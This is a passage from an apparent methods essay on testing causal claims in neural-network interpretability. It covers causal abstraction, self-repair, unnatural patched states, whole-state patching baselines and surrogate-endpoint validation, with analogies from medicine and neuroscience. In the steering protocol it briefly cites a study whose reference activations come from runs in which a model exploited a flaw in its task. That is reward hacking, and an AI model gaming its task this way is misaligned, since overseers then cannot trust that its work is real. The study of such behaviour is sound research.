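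Randomizing all the weights is sometimes too crude. An untrained language model writes gibberish, so beating it at truthful answering would prove little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomizing the weights in only one block of the network, rotating a layer's activations at random, using a partly trained version of the model, or shuffling the labels. For a truthfulness vector, a researcher could randomly relabel answers as true or false, build a new vector from them, and steer with it. Any improvement that remains can't come from information about truth in the vector. The paper calls passing such controls a low bar, because a trained network can easily beat a random one and still not work as the researcher proposes.

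### When the alignment map does the work

Some methods find a mechanism in an untrained network almost every time. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher specifies an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the network's hidden activations into a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers are supposed to hold a variable from the algorithm.

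To test the map, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces those numbers in one run with their values from the other, converts the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a version of this method with a linear map that can only rotate or reflect the activations.

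Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough suitable places for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
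5. The network solves the task.

Because each input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently powerful map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After a swap, the map can compute the answer the algorithm requires and set the activations to values that make the network output that answer. The map has then done the computation, and the network has only kept its inputs distinct and produced the output that the map selected.

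The experiments show that training can find such maps in practice, even when the network does not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the right name. Their proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a small untrained network that compared pairs of vectors for equality, the most complex map reached over 80%.

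In the equality task, the choice of map also changed where the mechanism appeared to be. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on the trained network, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, so the relevant variables seemed easier to find in earlier layers. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

Powerful maps did not always succeed. In one algorithm for the equality task, a variable copied the first vector, and accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their non-linear map, since the activations seem to contain the necessary information. The theorem guarantees that some map exists, but not that a map of a given size will work.

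Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test more discriminating. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task. Simpler non-linear maps also needed a more fully trained model, while the most complex one succeeded throughout training. A researcher can therefore compare trained and untrained networks using maps of the same complexity. If accuracy reaches 100% in both, the result is no evidence that training produced the proposed mechanism.

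But the restriction assumes something about how networks store information. If a model represents a variable non-linearly, a linear map may miss it, while a map flexible enough to find it may also appear to find it in a model that doesn't represent it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

### Redundancy and self-repair

The main objection to using necessity as a criterion is that several parts of a network may be able to do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. Suppose a model gives the right answer if either of two heads supplies the right name, and normally both do. Removing either head alone doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither is involved, even though removing both destroys the behaviour.

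The same arrangement can violate causal necessity during steering. A vector might change the output of only one head on some prompts and only the other head on others. A researcher who names a single head as the mediator will then find prompts where the answer changed but that head's output did not. These prompts refute the claim that the head carries the entire effect, but it may well carry the effect on the other prompts.

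In self-repair, a part that normally contributes little takes over when another part fails. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023. Researchers studying how GPT-2 Small completes names had already found something similar. When they disabled the attention heads that normally copy the correct name, backup heads did more of the copying.

Similarly, after someone donates a kidney, the remaining one works harder and makes up much of the lost capacity. The donor's good health doesn't show that the donated kidney never filtered blood.

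A researcher can detect self-repair by preventing the backup from responding. Suppose head A normally adds 1.0 to the score of the correct answer and head B adds nothing, but B adds 0.9 if A is missing.

| Experiment | A's contribution | B's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both heads alone | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Remove A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Remove A and hold B at its usual output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

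Removing head A lowers the total by only 0.1, which makes A look unimportant. With B held fixed, removing A lowers the total by 1.0, A's entire usual contribution. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The model performs almost as well without A, even though A normally produces the whole effect.

Self-repair therefore makes a failed ablation weaker evidence against a hypothesis. But a defender of almost any mechanism could blame a negative result on an unknown backup, so the defender should have to identify the backup and show that disabling it along with the original head removes the behaviour, while disabling the same number of random heads does not. This test may be hard to arrange. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions for overdetermined networks, but warns that when the redundancy depends on context, researchers do not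 know in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

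## Testing whether the intervention creates abnormal internal states

Steering, ablation and patching can put a network into an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. If the behaviour then changes, the researcher may have learned how the network reacts to that abnormal state but very little about how it normally works.

Doctors face this problem with hormones, because replacing a normal amount differs from giving far too much. Shalender Bhasin and colleagues suppressed the natural testosterone of 61 younger and 60 older men and gave them one of five weekly doses, from 25 to 600 mg, for five months. Leg strength rose with the dose in both groups, according to *Comparing the Impacts of Testosterone and Exercise on Lean Body Mass*. Another review, *Circulating Testosterone as the Hormonal Basis of Sex Differences in Athletic Performance*, reports that such doses produce blood levels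 from well below the normal male range to well above it, and that muscle keeps growing as the level rises. It uses this evidence to argue that testosterone explains most or all of the difference in lean body mass between men and women. Only the results within natural levels can support that argument, because the results above them show how muscle responds to more testosterone than untreated people have.

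The statistical criteria for surrogates, such as Prentice's, include no exact test for whether an intervention puts the body in a state it would never reach by itself. Dose-response evidence comes closest, because it shows whether the effect already appears at normal levels. Checks for off-target effects, such as torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, can reveal that a drug has disturbed something else. Neither is conclusive, because a drug can keep a biomarker in the normal range while changing something nobody measured.

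### Normal values in abnormal combinations

A state can be abnormal even if every value in it is normal. Many people are 195 cm tall and many weigh 45 kg, but hardly any healthy adult does both. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching can create such combinations. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. One state lies at the right-hand edge and another at the top, so relative to the centre they are (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of one into the other gives:

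patched state = (r, r)

distance from the centre = √(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

Each coordinate's value occurs naturally, but the patched state is 41% further from the centre than any natural state can be. Copying coordinates always produces a natural state only if every combination of individually normal values also occurs naturally. Among convex sets of natural states (those without dents or holes), only a box with its sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

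The proof guarantees only that some patches leave the natural range. If the states are spread evenly over the disc, a patch between two random states lands outside it only about 10% of the time. How often this happens in a real model therefore has to be measured, and Grant and colleagues examined three common methods. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of activations to a new activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation down into a few learned features and rebuilds it from them. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues examined, trains a direction for patching.

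For each method, Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. Rebuilding the activations with the sparse autoencoder caused this even when no feature was changed. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because some departures from the natural range are harmless.

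### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure in the null space is harmless for many purposes because it does not affect later layers. A departure can also be harmless if the output of later layers depends only on whether a value is positive, so that an unusual 7 has the same effect as an ordinary 3.

The harmful cases involve dormant pathways, which Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. They built a small network that adds three units into a score, where a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. Adding the average difference between the classes to each B state should turn it into an A.

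| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds both times. But in the first B state, the entire score comes from unit 3, which no natural state activates. In the second, the score comes from unit 1, as it does in a natural A.

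Grant and colleagues also moved the patched states to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The score was then no longer positive, which they take to confirm that the original effect came from the departure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest point is the average of the two A states, and the network scores that average 0, so it would not count as an A under any theory of the patch. The activity of unit 3 is better evidence because it does not depend on treating an average of natural states as natural.

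A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can favour a third class, C. The network classifies the first patched B state as A when this signal is below 0.75 and as C when it is above. Without the patch, it classifies none of the four natural states as C until the signal exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only with signals below 0.75 would miss this difference.

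To keep patched states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the direction. They average natural states that already have the values the patched state should have. The penalty increases with the patched state's distance from this average and with their difference in direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing the accuracy of the patches. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%.

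Directions trained with the penalty on one group of classes also worked better on another. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. The runs used three different training methods, so part of this relationship may reflect other differences between the methods. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. The penalty also requires the researcher to know which natural states have the right values, which is often part of what the experiment is meant to establish.

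Another remedy is to steer along a curve. If a model represents the hours of the day as points around a circle, a straight line from noon to six o'clock passes through the centre, which represents no hour, whereas a path around the circle passes through the hours between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares these two kinds of path, using a curve fitted to natural activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tests them on a model that predicts numbers from distributions with different averages but the same spread. Steering in a straight line took the predictions far from any distribution with that spread, while steering along the curve kept them much closer. A researcher who saw only the straight-line result might conclude that the model's average and spread are entangled, when the result was caused by the choice of path.

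### A part that does more than the whole

An intervention may also have an abnormally large effect. In published experiments, patching one learned direction often changes the output more than patching the entire state that contains it. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, patching a direction found by distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether the network or the method produces the excess effect.

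Their reference is whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at a chosen place from one run into another. It involves no training, so it cannot have been optimised to produce a larger effect. They measure effects in units of T, the change in the answer's log odds from replacing the whole input. If every route from the input to the answer passes through the copied state, whole-state patching produces an effect of exactly T. This condition always holds at the readout, the state at the last token after the last layer.

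To see how a part can exceed the whole, let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states and w the rate at which the output changes with each activation. For small changes, the effect of a patch is approximately the product of w and the change it makes. If p and q are orthogonal parts of Δ that add up to it, then:

w · Δ = w · p + w · q

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts combined push the output in the opposite direction.

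Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two activations. The input changes only the first, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the state by about (0.854, 0.354) and has an effect of 1.207. The remaining change, (0.146, −0.354), has an effect of −0.207. The extra effect comes from changing the second activation by 0.354, even though it has the same value in both natural runs.

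They found a much larger excess in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The prompt was a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", followed by an unfinished conclusion, and the other run used a negative review. Copying one learned direction out of 896 dimensions at the readout changed the log odds of "terrible" over "great" by 2.98T, averaged over 100 pairs of reviews. Copying all 896 dimensions changes them by exactly T, so to first order the remaining 895 must reduce the log odds by about 2T.

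The largest effect that a single direction can have depends on the angle θ between the average change in the state and the direction that the output depends on. If all the pairs of inputs share that output direction:

largest effect ÷ T = ½ × (1 + 1 ÷ cos θ)

At an angle of zero, the effect of a part can't exceed the effect of the whole. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, so a part could have an effect of up to about 3.3T. Most of the change in the state was therefore irrelevant to the answer, and a direction that mixed some of this irrelevant change with the relevant part could have an inflated effect.

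Whether training finds such a direction depends on the objective. Distributed alignment search normally uses cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer until the model is almost certain. Across fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, this produced an effect above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same initial directions but rewarded an effect close to T, the resulting effect was typically within 3% of T. Earlier in the network, training towards T still tended to produce an effect larger than the whole-state effect, but training towards the whole-state effect came close to it.

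This is good evidence that the objective determines the size of the effect. It also means that if training aimed to match the whole state, a match is not evidence for a direction.

The learned direction could exceed T because it isolates the concept, while the whole state also carries something that works against it. In CausalGym's tasks on grammatical number, one sentence may have "senators" as its subject and the other "minister", so the word changes along with the number. Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that differed only in number, and the learned direction still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the word had no effect on average. The new pairs remove the most obvious candidate, the change of word, but can't rule out an opposing feature of the plural form itself.

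### Reporting the whole state beside the part

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever a researcher reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. Since some effects appear only in combination, also measure what the place adds when the researcher patches it together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use whichever effect is larger.
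2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state has no reliable one, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

They also repeat each learned intervention while holding all later attention weights at their unpatched values. This shows how much of the effect depends on changing where the model attends. The results for the film review, in units of T, were:

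| Place | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

At layer 10, the whole state at "cherished" has a small effect, and most of the learned effect disappears when attention can't change. Someone who mapped only the learned effects would still conclude that the word matters a great deal there. Across six small models, the learned direction reliably had a larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places the input change could reach.

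The check measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot show whether the direction is the right one. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, the misleading direction passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. In their experiment on names, there would be an excess for the direction they trusted in the residual stream, which reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream at the same location. A ratio above one is therefore a reason to discount the size of an effect, but not to reject the direction.

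Whole-state patching isn't always natural either. At the readout it reproduces a state from a real run, but at a single word it combines that word's state from one run with the other words' states from another, and these may never occur together. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and the verb changed the sentiment answer by about 120% of T, more than replacing the whole input did. The method isn't trained, so it can't be optimized to find such combinations, but it can still produce them by accident.

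### When the rest of the system reacts

Neuroscientists have found that disturbing one brain region can impair a skill that depends on another. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied the courtship song of zebra finches. A region called Nif sends signals to HVC, which seems to generate the song's timing. The researchers injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons into the Nif of five birds. The birds still sang, but so badly that they sounded like young birds starting to learn. Birds whose Nif had been permanently destroyed, however, sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later, without having practised in between. This is evidence against the natural conclusion from the first experiment, that Nif produces part of the song.

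Recordings from HVC suggest why. In four birds, the researchers destroyed most of Nif on one side while monitoring HVC on the same side. HVC's activity immediately fell sharply, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The activity then recovered, and the song recovered by the second day. HVC apparently relied on Nif for stimulation but not for the pattern of the song, and it adjusted to the loss. Otchy and colleagues call this role permissive, as opposed to an instructive role, in which a region supplies essential information.

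Their control experiments show how hard this is to detect. An injection just above Nif, closer to HVC, did not affect the song, so the drug had not leaked into HVC. A third of the dose in Nif had much the same effect as the full dose. The intervention was in the right place and not obviously too strong, but it still gave a misleading picture of what Nif does. Similarly, silencing part of the motor cortex in rats ruined a learned pattern of lever presses that survived permanent damage to the same area. In Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, warns that such techniques may show that a circuit can perform a function but not that it normally does.

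Permanent damage can mislead in the opposite direction when another area can do the same job. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a temporary impairment, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the finches with self-repair in language models. In both cases, the measured effect combines what the component did with how the rest of the system responded to the intervention. A network's weights are fixed, so a researcher can't wait two days for it to adjust, but can choose a replacement value that disturbs the other components as little as possible.

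Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a component's value can do two kinds of damage. It deletes the information the component carried, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant value that least damages the model's predictions. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, for the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as a value of zero, 33.0% as much as the component's average, and 17.7% as much as a value taken from a random other input. The value from another input is natural in itself, so most of its damage probably came from clashing with the rest of the state.

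Optimal ablation gives a low estimate of a component's importance by design, because it replaces the component's output with the value that does the least damage. The component may never take that value naturally. Even so, the gap between this estimate and the one from zero ablation is large enough to show that zero ablation can greatly exaggerate how much a model relies on a component.

### A practical protocol

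Before claiming that a model naturally uses a proposed mediator, a researcher should record the mediator's values on ordinary inputs and intervene with values from that range. Where possible, the replacement value should come from an input that differs only in the relevant respect, so that it also fits the rest of the model's internal state. For an ablation, it helps to compare several replacement values, including an optimal constant. If the component seems important only when it is set to zero, the effect probably comes from the choice of zero.

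For steering, the researcher can compare the size of the shift with how much activations naturally vary in the same direction. A shift of 3 is small if the standard deviation in that direction is 10, but very large if it is 0.5. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, based on the mean and covariance of unsteered activations. The choice of reference activations should match the claim. In this paper, they come from 42 runs in which the model exploited a flaw in its task, so "normal" means normal for a model doing this.

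The next check is a dose curve, which shows the effect at several steering strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people usually set the strength by ad hoc tuning, and that too much steering degrades performance. Reporting a single tuned strength does not show how the effect changes with strength. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports refusal rates and the share of degenerate answers at four strengths, for several vectors that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse requests. With one vector, refusals rose from 22% at the lowest strength to 70% at the third and 92% at the highest, while degenerate answers rose from 0% to 1% and then 21%. With another, refusals reached 99% at the third strength and 100% at the highest, with no degenerate answers. Even then, fluent text does not show that the model's internal state was natural. For a claim about natural use, the relevant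 part of the curve is the part within the natural range.

The researcher should then compare the result with whole-state patching. Steering doesn't require a second run to copy from, but the researcher can usually supply one. For a refusal vector, this could be a run on a similar prompt that the model refuses without steering. Suppose copying the whole state from that run raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, while steering raises it by 5 points within the natural range and by 80 points at four times the natural maximum. The direction is then an effective way to control refusal, but judging by these results, it plays at most a small part in the model's ordinary refusals.

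Finally, the researcher should choose unrelated behaviours in advance and measure them at every intervention strength. For refusal, these might include arithmetic, grammar and answers to plainly harmless questions. The tests should cover varied contexts, because a hidden pathway may affect the output in only some of them. In the finches, testing other behaviours might have revealed nothing wrong, because the disturbance was in the region that produces song. It therefore also helps to record the components that receive the mediator's output, as it did with HVC.

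### What an unnatural intervention can still show

Wu and colleagues consider pathways that open only under intervention to be facts about the network, and in one sense they are right. Very high doses of testosterone do build muscle, and a patch that activates a silent unit does change the output. Such experiments can fully support a claim of control if the claim states the intervention's strength and conditions. They can also support a claim of mediation, because blocking the silent unit would show that the intervention works through it.

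The reply fails for natural use. Joshi and colleagues express an interventional question as a comparison between the model's ordinary behaviour and its behaviour after someone sets an internal variable to a chosen value. That value need not occur naturally, so the answer may hold only for values that the model never produces. An unnatural intervention also cannot establish identification, which requires knowing where the model ordinarily performs the computation or what the mediator ordinarily represents.

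Researchers sometimes have good reason to push activations outside their natural range. For example, moving activations a long way along a direction is a sensible way to test whether later layers ignore it. Unused pathways may also matter for safety if an unusual prompt could activate them. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs can activate the pathways that their learned directions use. If someone found a prompt that did, the claim that the model naturally uses the pathway would be true for that prompt.

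## Testing whether effects agree across many interventions

The tests so far each examine a single intervention, which yields only one pair of average effects, one on the proposed mediator and one on the outcome. Suppose a drug lowers a biomarker by 10 points and deaths by 2%. A second drug that lowers the biomarker by 20 points might reduce deaths by 4%, by 2% or not at all, and we can't tell which from the first trial.

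### One point per trial

A regulator needs to know whether drugs with larger effects on the biomarker save more lives. Data from the first trial can show that patients with better biomarker values live longer, but enrolling more patients in it does not answer the regulator's question, because they all take the same drug or the same placebo.

In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues therefore proposed a method that treats each trial as one observation. The analyst plots the treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate, with one point per trial, and fits a line. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, call this meta-analytic framework the gold standard for evaluating surrogates.

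The method separates two kinds of association. Individual-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome go together among patients in the same arm of the same trial. Trial-level R² measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. If a is the true effect on the surrogate in each trial and b the true effect on the outcome, then:

trial-level R² = cov(a, b)² ÷ [var(a) × var(b)]

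A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a line, and 0 means a line through them has no predictive value. A biomarker can score high on the first measure and low on the second, as HDL cholesterol seems to.

R² does not say how large an effect on the surrogate is large enough. For this, Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse introduced the surrogate threshold effect in 2006. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which an analyst can confidently predict some benefit. Suppose the fitted line passes through zero with a slope of 0.5, and predictions for a new trial have a margin of 0.2 either way. The lowest plausible effect on the outcome is then:

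0.5 × a − 0.2

A drug that improves the surrogate by 0.3 has a predicted benefit of 0.15, but the true effect could plausibly be as low as −0.05. The lower limit reaches zero when the improvement in the surrogate is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which is the threshold. If the margin were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 0.8. A surrogate is of little use if no drug can move it that far, even if its correlation with the outcome is statistically significant. In a real analysis, the margin is wider when there are few trials and for drugs whose effect on the surrogate is unusually large or small.

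### Twelve years to validate bone density

Osteoporosis makes bones fragile, but fractures are infrequent enough that a trial has to follow many people to count them. According to a history by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, these trials usually enroll 10,000 to 16,000 participants and cost more than $500 million. Bone mineral density (BMD), which is measured with a scan, was an obvious surrogate. Doctors had used it routinely since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it.

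In 2013 a group of academics began the SABRE project to pool those trials and compare each drug's effect on BMD with its effect on fractures. The Institute for Progress counts 50 randomized trials with more than 150,000 participants, while the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development* gives 52 trials and more than 160,000. On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified BMD at the total hip as a validated surrogate endpoint for trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis at risk of fracture. For both vertebral and non-vertebral fractures, at least one measure of BMD had a trial-level R² above 0.65, a common benchmark for strong surrogacy. At an R² of 0.65, differences in the effect on BMD leave about a third of the variation between trials in the effect on fractures unexplained.

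The team spent most of the twelve years finding datasets, negotiating access to them, and then waiting for the regulator, on a total budget of about $2 million. The data already existed, but they belonged to many companies, some of which had since merged or sold the drugs. Interpretability researchers have a great advantage because they can run hundreds of new interventions on the same model in a day.

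The decision covers a comparison between groups of patients. The review *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* points out that SABRE evaluated surrogacy at the trial level, so its result does not establish that a patient's own change in BMD predicts whether that patient will break a bone. The result also does not show how much of the protection comes from the added density.

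### A good predictor need not be a mechanism

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same method to products built on language models. Teams at Spotify, where Schultzberg works, and at most other large technology companies can run A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version of a product and others the old one. These tests take time, so teams also use offline evaluations, or evals, which score the system's answers to a fixed set of tasks. Here the eval is the surrogate, each product change takes the place of a trial, and the outcome is something users do, such as returning with the same problem.

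Schultzberg proves that mediation within each intervention and prediction across interventions are logically independent. Either can hold completely while the other fails completely.

The first half of the proof describes a set of interventions in which the surrogate captures the whole effect, as Prentice's criteria require, but is useless for prediction. Each intervention raises the surrogate by 1 or 2, and the outcome depends on the treatment only through the surrogate. But the size and direction of this dependence differ between interventions:

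| Intervention | Effect on surrogate | Change in outcome per unit of surrogate | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The four are equally common, so a new intervention that raises the surrogate by 2 is as likely to be C as D. Someone who knows only the size of that increase cannot tell whether the intervention helps or harms.

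In the second half, the treatment changes the surrogate and the outcome separately but by the same amount. The effect on the surrogate then perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome, even though the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. Suppose several antibiotics are tested against one infection. The drugs that kill more bacteria lower fever more and save more lives, so the effect on fever predicts the effect on survival. This would be true even if fever were harmless. Testing paracetamol would reveal the difference because it lowers fever without killing the bacteria.

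A validated predictor therefore need not be a mechanism, though a regulator who will only ever judge more antibiotics can live with that.

The first half of the proof applies less readily to neural networks than to drugs. It requires the link between surrogate and outcome to change from one intervention to the next, which is plausible when each trial enrols different patients. In a network with fixed weights, the layers after the proposed mediator stay the same, so two interventions that affect the answer only through the mediator, and give it the same value on the same prompt, must produce the same answer. If the answers differ, at least one of the interventions also affects the answer in another way. Disagreement is therefore evidence against complete mediation, but agreement does not prove it.

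### How noise hides a strong relationship

Researchers never see the true effects, only estimates of them, and the errors in those estimates make a surrogate look worse than it is. Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented customer support agent. The eval scores whether the agent's replies resolve a customer's problem correctly. The outcome is whether the customer gets a resolution without needing a human or coming back within seven days. Across past changes to the agent, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and the true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 (both in squared percentage points), and the true R² is 0.6. Measurement error adds a variance of 1 to the eval effects and 0.09 to the outcome effects. The R² that the team calculates from its records is then:

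0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

If the team knows how large its measurement errors are, it can subtract their variances before calculating R² and recover the 0.6, apart from sampling error. This correction assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and the corrected R² averaged 0.98 instead of 0.6. Correlated errors are likely when a team calculates both effects from the same user sessions.

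Even a true R² of 0.6 leaves much doubt about any single change. The average change in the example improves the outcome by 0.05 points, so before seeing an eval result the team should expect about 43% of changes to fail to improve the outcome. Suppose the eval shows a gain of 2.5 points for one change. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the predicted effect on the outcome is 0.236 points with a standard deviation of 0.216, which leaves about a 14% chance that the real effect is zero or negative. For a measured gain of 4 points, the predicted effect is 0.375 points and that chance falls to about 4%.

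A team that accepts a 10% risk would release a change without an A/B test only if the eval gain was at least 2.94 points. This is the surrogate threshold effect again, with a stated probability in place of a fixed margin. By the same standard, the team would drop a change if its eval gain was below −3.02 points. The rule decides about a fifth of all changes, and the rest still need an A/B test.

These figures apply to a team that knows the true relationship. Schultzberg simulated teams that had to estimate it, with a target error rate of 5%. The rule's error rate exceeded 5% for 20% of teams with 100 past changes and 6% of teams with 400. Few interpretability papers report close to 100 distinct interventions on one mediator.

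The only real data in the paper come from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. Schultzberg had a language model rate how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and compared the differences in rating with the differences in clicks for 183 pairs of headlines. Both measurements were fairly precise, but R² was only 0.023 even after correction for noise. At a 10% risk, the rule would have let a new headline skip an A/B test only if it was rated 134 points higher than the old one on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes needed a test.

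This is the right response to a bad surrogate, but Upworthy was an easy case because nobody should have expected clarity to predict clicks well. A headline that tells readers everything may give them less reason to click. The paper does not yet show an eval that passes the test on a real language-model product.

### The same test for a proposed mediator

The method carries over to interpretability if each intervention on a network takes the place of a trial. Suppose a researcher claims that a direction in layer 15 carries a model's decision to refuse a request. The researcher would gather many interventions that affect this direction in different ways, such as steering vectors built from different prompts, patches from other inputs, and ablations of the heads that write to it. Some should push the activation up, some should push it down, and some should barely move it. The test then has four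 steps:

1. On one set of prompts, measure how far each intervention moves the mediator.
2. Use some of the interventions to estimate how much the refusal rate changes for each unit of movement.
3. Write down the predicted change in refusals for every remaining intervention before looking at its effect on behaviour.
4. Measure those effects on a second set of prompts, and regress the observed effects on the predicted ones.

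The second set of prompts keeps errors in the two measurements from moving together, as they did in Schultzberg's simulation. The regression is:

observed effect = c + d × predicted effect + error

If the hypothesis is right, c should be close to 0, d should be close to 1, and the errors should be small. R² alone can't establish that all three conditions hold. For example, four interventions might have predicted effects of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and observed effects of 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. The points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, but c is 0.15 and d is 0.5. Refusals rise by 15 percentage points even when the hypothesis predicts no change, which suggests the interventions share a side effect. The value of d means the mediator has half the influence the researcher expected.

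How researchers score the behaviour can distort the result too. They often have another language model grade the answers, and the grader may be less accurate on steered text than on ordinary text. Schultzberg works through a case in which the true share of good answers rises by 2 points, to 65%. The grader recognizes 90% of good answers from the old system but only 87% from the new one, and it marks 5% of bad answers from each as good. The measured share therefore falls by 0.25 points. Grading more answers makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. If people also grade a sample from both systems, the researcher can estimate the grader's accuracy on each and correct for it.

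### Does causal tracing predict where edits work?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* was an early test of this kind, though Peter Hase and colleagues did not present it as surrogate validation. They asked whether causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed.

Causal tracing first adds random noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as "Paris", so that the model can no longer complete "Paris is located in". The researcher then restores the original activations at one place, or in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those activations carry the fact. ROME, a method for editing facts, edits an MLP layer that was chosen using such results.

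Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. They edited each fact with ROME at several layers and compared the success of the edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. If edits work best where the model stores the fact, the two should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted three regressions to predict the success of an edit:

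| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changed | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
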